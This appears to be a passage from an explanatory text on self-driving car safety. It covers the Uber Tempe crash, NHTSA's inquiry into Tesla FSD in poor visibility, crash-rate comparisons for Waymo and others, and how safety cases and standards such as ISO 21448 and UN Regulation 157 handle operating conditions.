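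When the software predicted a collision, the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman and could no longer stop in time. The software then waited one second before braking. Uber had added this pause because it worried about false alarms and expected the operator to intervene. After the pause, the system slowed the SUV only gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. If the system had immediately braked as hard as it was allowed to, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. But the system also limited how quickly braking could increase, and with that limit the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

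Darkness affected the cameras. The woman became visible in the forward video only about two seconds before impact, when the SUV was some 38 metres away. But radar and LiDAR had already been tracking her for more than three seconds by then. The timeline doesn't show why the software kept changing its classification of her, so darkness may also have contributed to that, but a better night camera would not have stopped the software from discarding her track. The location was not new either, since Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The street lamps were on and the road was dry.

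The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system drove. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because slowing the SUV gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and production cars did much worse in the IIHS night tests.

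After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as allowed even if a collision is unavoidable. It also enabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system drove. None of these changes improved how the sensors worked in the dark. If Uber had blamed only the darkness, it might have restricted testing to daylight without fixing faults that could also endanger people crossing mid-block during the day.

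### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also relies on a person to take over. It is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras alone. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

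The alleged defect is in the FSD software that Tesla calls degradation detection, which should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

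A late warning is nearly useless to a driver who has stopped paying attention. In the earlier stopping example, a driver who takes two seconds to look up and brake covers 33 metres before the car starts to slow, and needs about 56 metres in total to stop on a dry road. The monitor therefore has to detect fog or glare while the cameras' range is still longer than the distance the car would need to stop by itself.

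Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company said that it had eliminated the effect of glare by using the sensor's direct photon counts. But in March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars.

On 2 July, NHTSA requested the test results. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The inquiry excludes ordinary darkness and rain, which NHTSA says headlights and wipers may deal with.

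The inquiry was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that it covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. That month a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. As was true at first in Tempe, the time of the crash and the road conditions are known, but the cause is not. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that the system was active.

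Nine crashes among millions of cars can't show how much fog or glare raises the risk. Tesla's records were also too inconsistent to identify every relevant crash, so the true number may be higher. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, which would give an overall crash rate. A rate for fog would also require the number of miles driven in fog.

### Crashes at dusk, in rain and at roadworks

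The same gap weakens the best-known study of crashes by condition. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Of the automated vehicles, 1,099 were designed to drive themselves and 1,001 had driver assistance. The study matched crashes with similar circumstances and estimated how the odds differed in each condition.

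For the self-driving systems, the odds ratio was 5.25 at dawn or dusk, 1.99 when turning and 0.34 in rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret the dawn or dusk figure as a crash risk 5.25 times that of human drivers, and suggest that sensors adapt slowly to changing light. This explanation is plausible because low sun causes trouble for cameras and LiDAR, but the data don't test it.

The study compares automated vehicles' crashes with human drivers' crashes and includes no drives without a crash. The odds ratio therefore shows whether a condition is more common among automated vehicles' crashes, and it can be high even where they are safer than people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 5 crashes at dusk and 95 at other times, and that automated cars driving the same miles have 3 and 19. The automated cars crash 40% less often at dusk, but their odds ratio for dusk is (3/19)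 / (5/95) = 3 because they crash 80% less often at other times.

Exposure can also distort the ratio. A robotaxi fleet that is busiest in the early evening will have more of its crashes then, and one that parks during storms will have few crashes in heavy rain, even if it would drive badly in those conditions.

The dusk result also depends heavily on the matching. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human drivers', an odds ratio of about 0.7. Those 3.5% are only about 74 crashes, and they include crashes of driver-assistance cars. Matching reversed the direction of the result, which could still be right but needs confirmation from other data. The rain result changed in the opposite direction. Before matching, rain accounted for 11% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 5% of the human drivers', but after matching the odds ratio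 was 0.34. Much of that reversal probably comes from the driver-assistance cars, which had a far larger share of their crashes in rain than the self-driving cars did.

Work zones and the scenes of earlier incidents accounted for about 5% of crashes involving automated vehicles and 1.3% of those involving human-driven ones. This fits the difficulties described for construction, but again the study has no data on mileage through roadworks. A person was driving in 72% of the rear-end crashes where a self-driving car hit the vehicle in front, so those crashes are weak evidence about the software.

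Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used crashes that operators must report to NHTSA and avoided some of these problems by separating out the driverless cars. Turns across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 as of human drivers' crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding found higher odds for turning, but they counted every kind of turn and included cars with a person at the wheel. Jang considers the two results not directly comparable.

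Late detection should make a car run into things ahead of it, and driverless cars rarely did. In the more serious rear-end crashes, they hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. Abrupt braking could cause more vehicles to hit driverless cars from behind and so make the driverless cars look better than they are, although Jang found no sign of this in their movement at impact. Between 79% and nearly all of these driverless crashes involved Waymo, depending on the definition of "driverless", so the result mainly describes one company in the conditions where it chose to operate.

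### Matching the human drivers by place and time

Crash rates measure how often cars crash per mile, which the mix of crashes can't show, but calculating them requires mileage data that few operators other than Waymo publish. The most recent comparison that Jang cites, by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS (2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. An earlier study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), found that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

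Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

A fair comparison needs human drivers who faced similar conditions. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company already planned to tailor its human benchmarks to each ODD. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, match the human rate to where and when the robotaxis drive. The principle is a weighted average over small areas and times of day:

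matched human rate = sum over areas and hours of (share of robotaxi miles) × (human crash rate there and then)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 3. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the human rate matched to that mix is 5. A robotaxi rate of 2.5 is then 17% lower than the overall human rate but 50% lower than the matched rate. For a fleet that drove only in quiet suburbs, matching would lower the human rate and make the comparison less favorable to the robotaxis.

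This is the same arithmetic as reweighting training scenes, and it also becomes unreliable when the cells are very small. Each combination of area and hour needs enough human crashes and miles to give a stable crash rate.

Matching by place and hour also doesn't account for weather. If a fleet parks during storms, the human benchmark for the same streets still includes crashes that happened during storms. Suppose 5% of human driving takes place in storms and is four times as risky as the rest. The human crash rate is then 15% higher than it would be without the storms, and correcting for this would shrink a 68% reduction to about 63%. Storms alone are therefore unlikely to explain Waymo's advantage, but no one can use this comparison to estimate the risk of driving in a storm.

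### Rare and newly added conditions

A good overall crash rate can hide a high risk in rare conditions, just as an average miss rate can. Suppose a fleet has 2 crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 60 in snow, and snow makes up 0.1% of its miles. Its overall rate is 2.06, which would be very hard to distinguish from 2.

Estimating the crash rate in snow separately helps only if the fleet has driven enough miles in snow. If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 3/n. In 100 million miles, the illustrative fleet would have driven 100,000 in snow. Even if it had no crashes in those miles, its true crash rate in snow could be as high as 30 crashes per million miles, fifteen times the rate in ordinary conditions.

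Deaths are rarer still. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite one death per 108 million miles for human drivers in California. By the same rule, a company would need about 324 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse, and about 32 billion miles in all to show this for a condition that makes up 1% of its driving. Companies therefore have to rely on tests, simulation and less serious events for most individual conditions.

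When self-driving cars are first allowed to drive in a new condition, they have no safety record there, and their record from other conditions may not apply. For example, a record from driving at 45 mph may not apply at 65 mph, where a car has about twice the kinetic energy. A software update can also raise or lower the risk, and if it does, the miles driven before it become weaker evidence.

Crash rates also miss dangerous mistakes that don't lead to a crash. Waymo recalled its cars over how they handled flooded roads and closed freeway lanes in the same year that Teoh and colleagues published the 68% reduction. The two are compatible because the autumn entries into closed lanes caused no reported collisions, so they would not appear in a crash rate however many there were.

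### What a safety case has to prove

No crash record can cover every condition, so developers make a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments. Its claims hold only within the stated ODD. Developers derive requirements for each component from a requirement for the whole car. Testers who didn't build the model then check whether it meets its requirements.

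In the stopping example, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road needs 43 metres to stop for a pedestrian, so perception has to detect her at that distance or farther. If tests in real rain at night showed reliable detection only up to 35 metres, the developers could improve the detector or lower the car's speed in those conditions to about 53 km/h, at which it can stop within 35 metres. They could not work out that speed from an AP score.

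The safety case also needs evidence that the training and test data cover the ODD. Kroth and colleagues propose listing the elements of the intended ODD, checking which are missing from the recordings, and collecting those until coverage is adequate. Engineers can plan a drive down a narrow street or over tram tracks, but they can record temporary changes to the road only when they come across them. The evidence for construction zones will therefore probably be thinnest where layouts vary most.

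ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common way to describe an operational design domain (ODD), in terms of the fixed surroundings, the environmental conditions and the moving road users. A developer has to specify, for example, how much rain or what visibility the car can handle, instead of writing "most weather". Uber's limits in Tempe were less precise. They allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, excluded heavy rain and accumulated snow, and set no limit on lighting. The software enforced the map boundary, but operators had to judge the weather themselves. A precise description lets people check whether a car is inside its ODD, but it doesn't show that the car drives safely there.

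ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The Tempe car logged no sensor or system failure, and its software worked as designed, but the design didn't allow for someone crossing in the middle of a block. Under the standard, developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that can turn a system limitation into dangerous behaviour. They test the known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown scenarios through varied driving and simulation, and keep watching for them after release. Developers must justify their own threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies can follow the standard and accept different miss rates in fog.

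Government rules differ more in when they require evidence. The table compares some of the main rules in force in 2026 with the two standards.

| Standard or rule | Applies to | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34503 | Any automated driving system | A structured description of the operating conditions |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that depend on sensing and complex software | Triggering conditions, tests of known hazards, a search for unknown ones |
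| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Declared operating conditions, an audit of the safety process, track and road tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | An ODD description, a safety concept, tests, a safety management system, reports from use |
| US Standing General Order | Automated driving and some driver assistance | Crash reports after the event |

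Under the UN regulation, the car must also recognise when it is about to leave its permitted conditions, ask the driver to take over and stop if the driver doesn't respond. A company has to demonstrate this to an authority before it can sell the system. The authority's review therefore includes the monitor, which is the part under investigation at Tesla.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. NHTSA mostly intervenes afterwards, by collecting crash reports, demanding data and seeking recalls. States can add conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from the freeways. This approach lets companies learn from real traffic sooner, but other road users bear some of the risk if a problem first appears on the road.

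Jang found that the federal reports cover many crashes too minor for a police report, which makes them useful for spotting a new kind of failure. They can show that a car crashed in the rain or beside roadworks, but not how many miles the fleet drove there without crashing. A regulator who wants to check a safety case for each condition would have to require that mileage data too.
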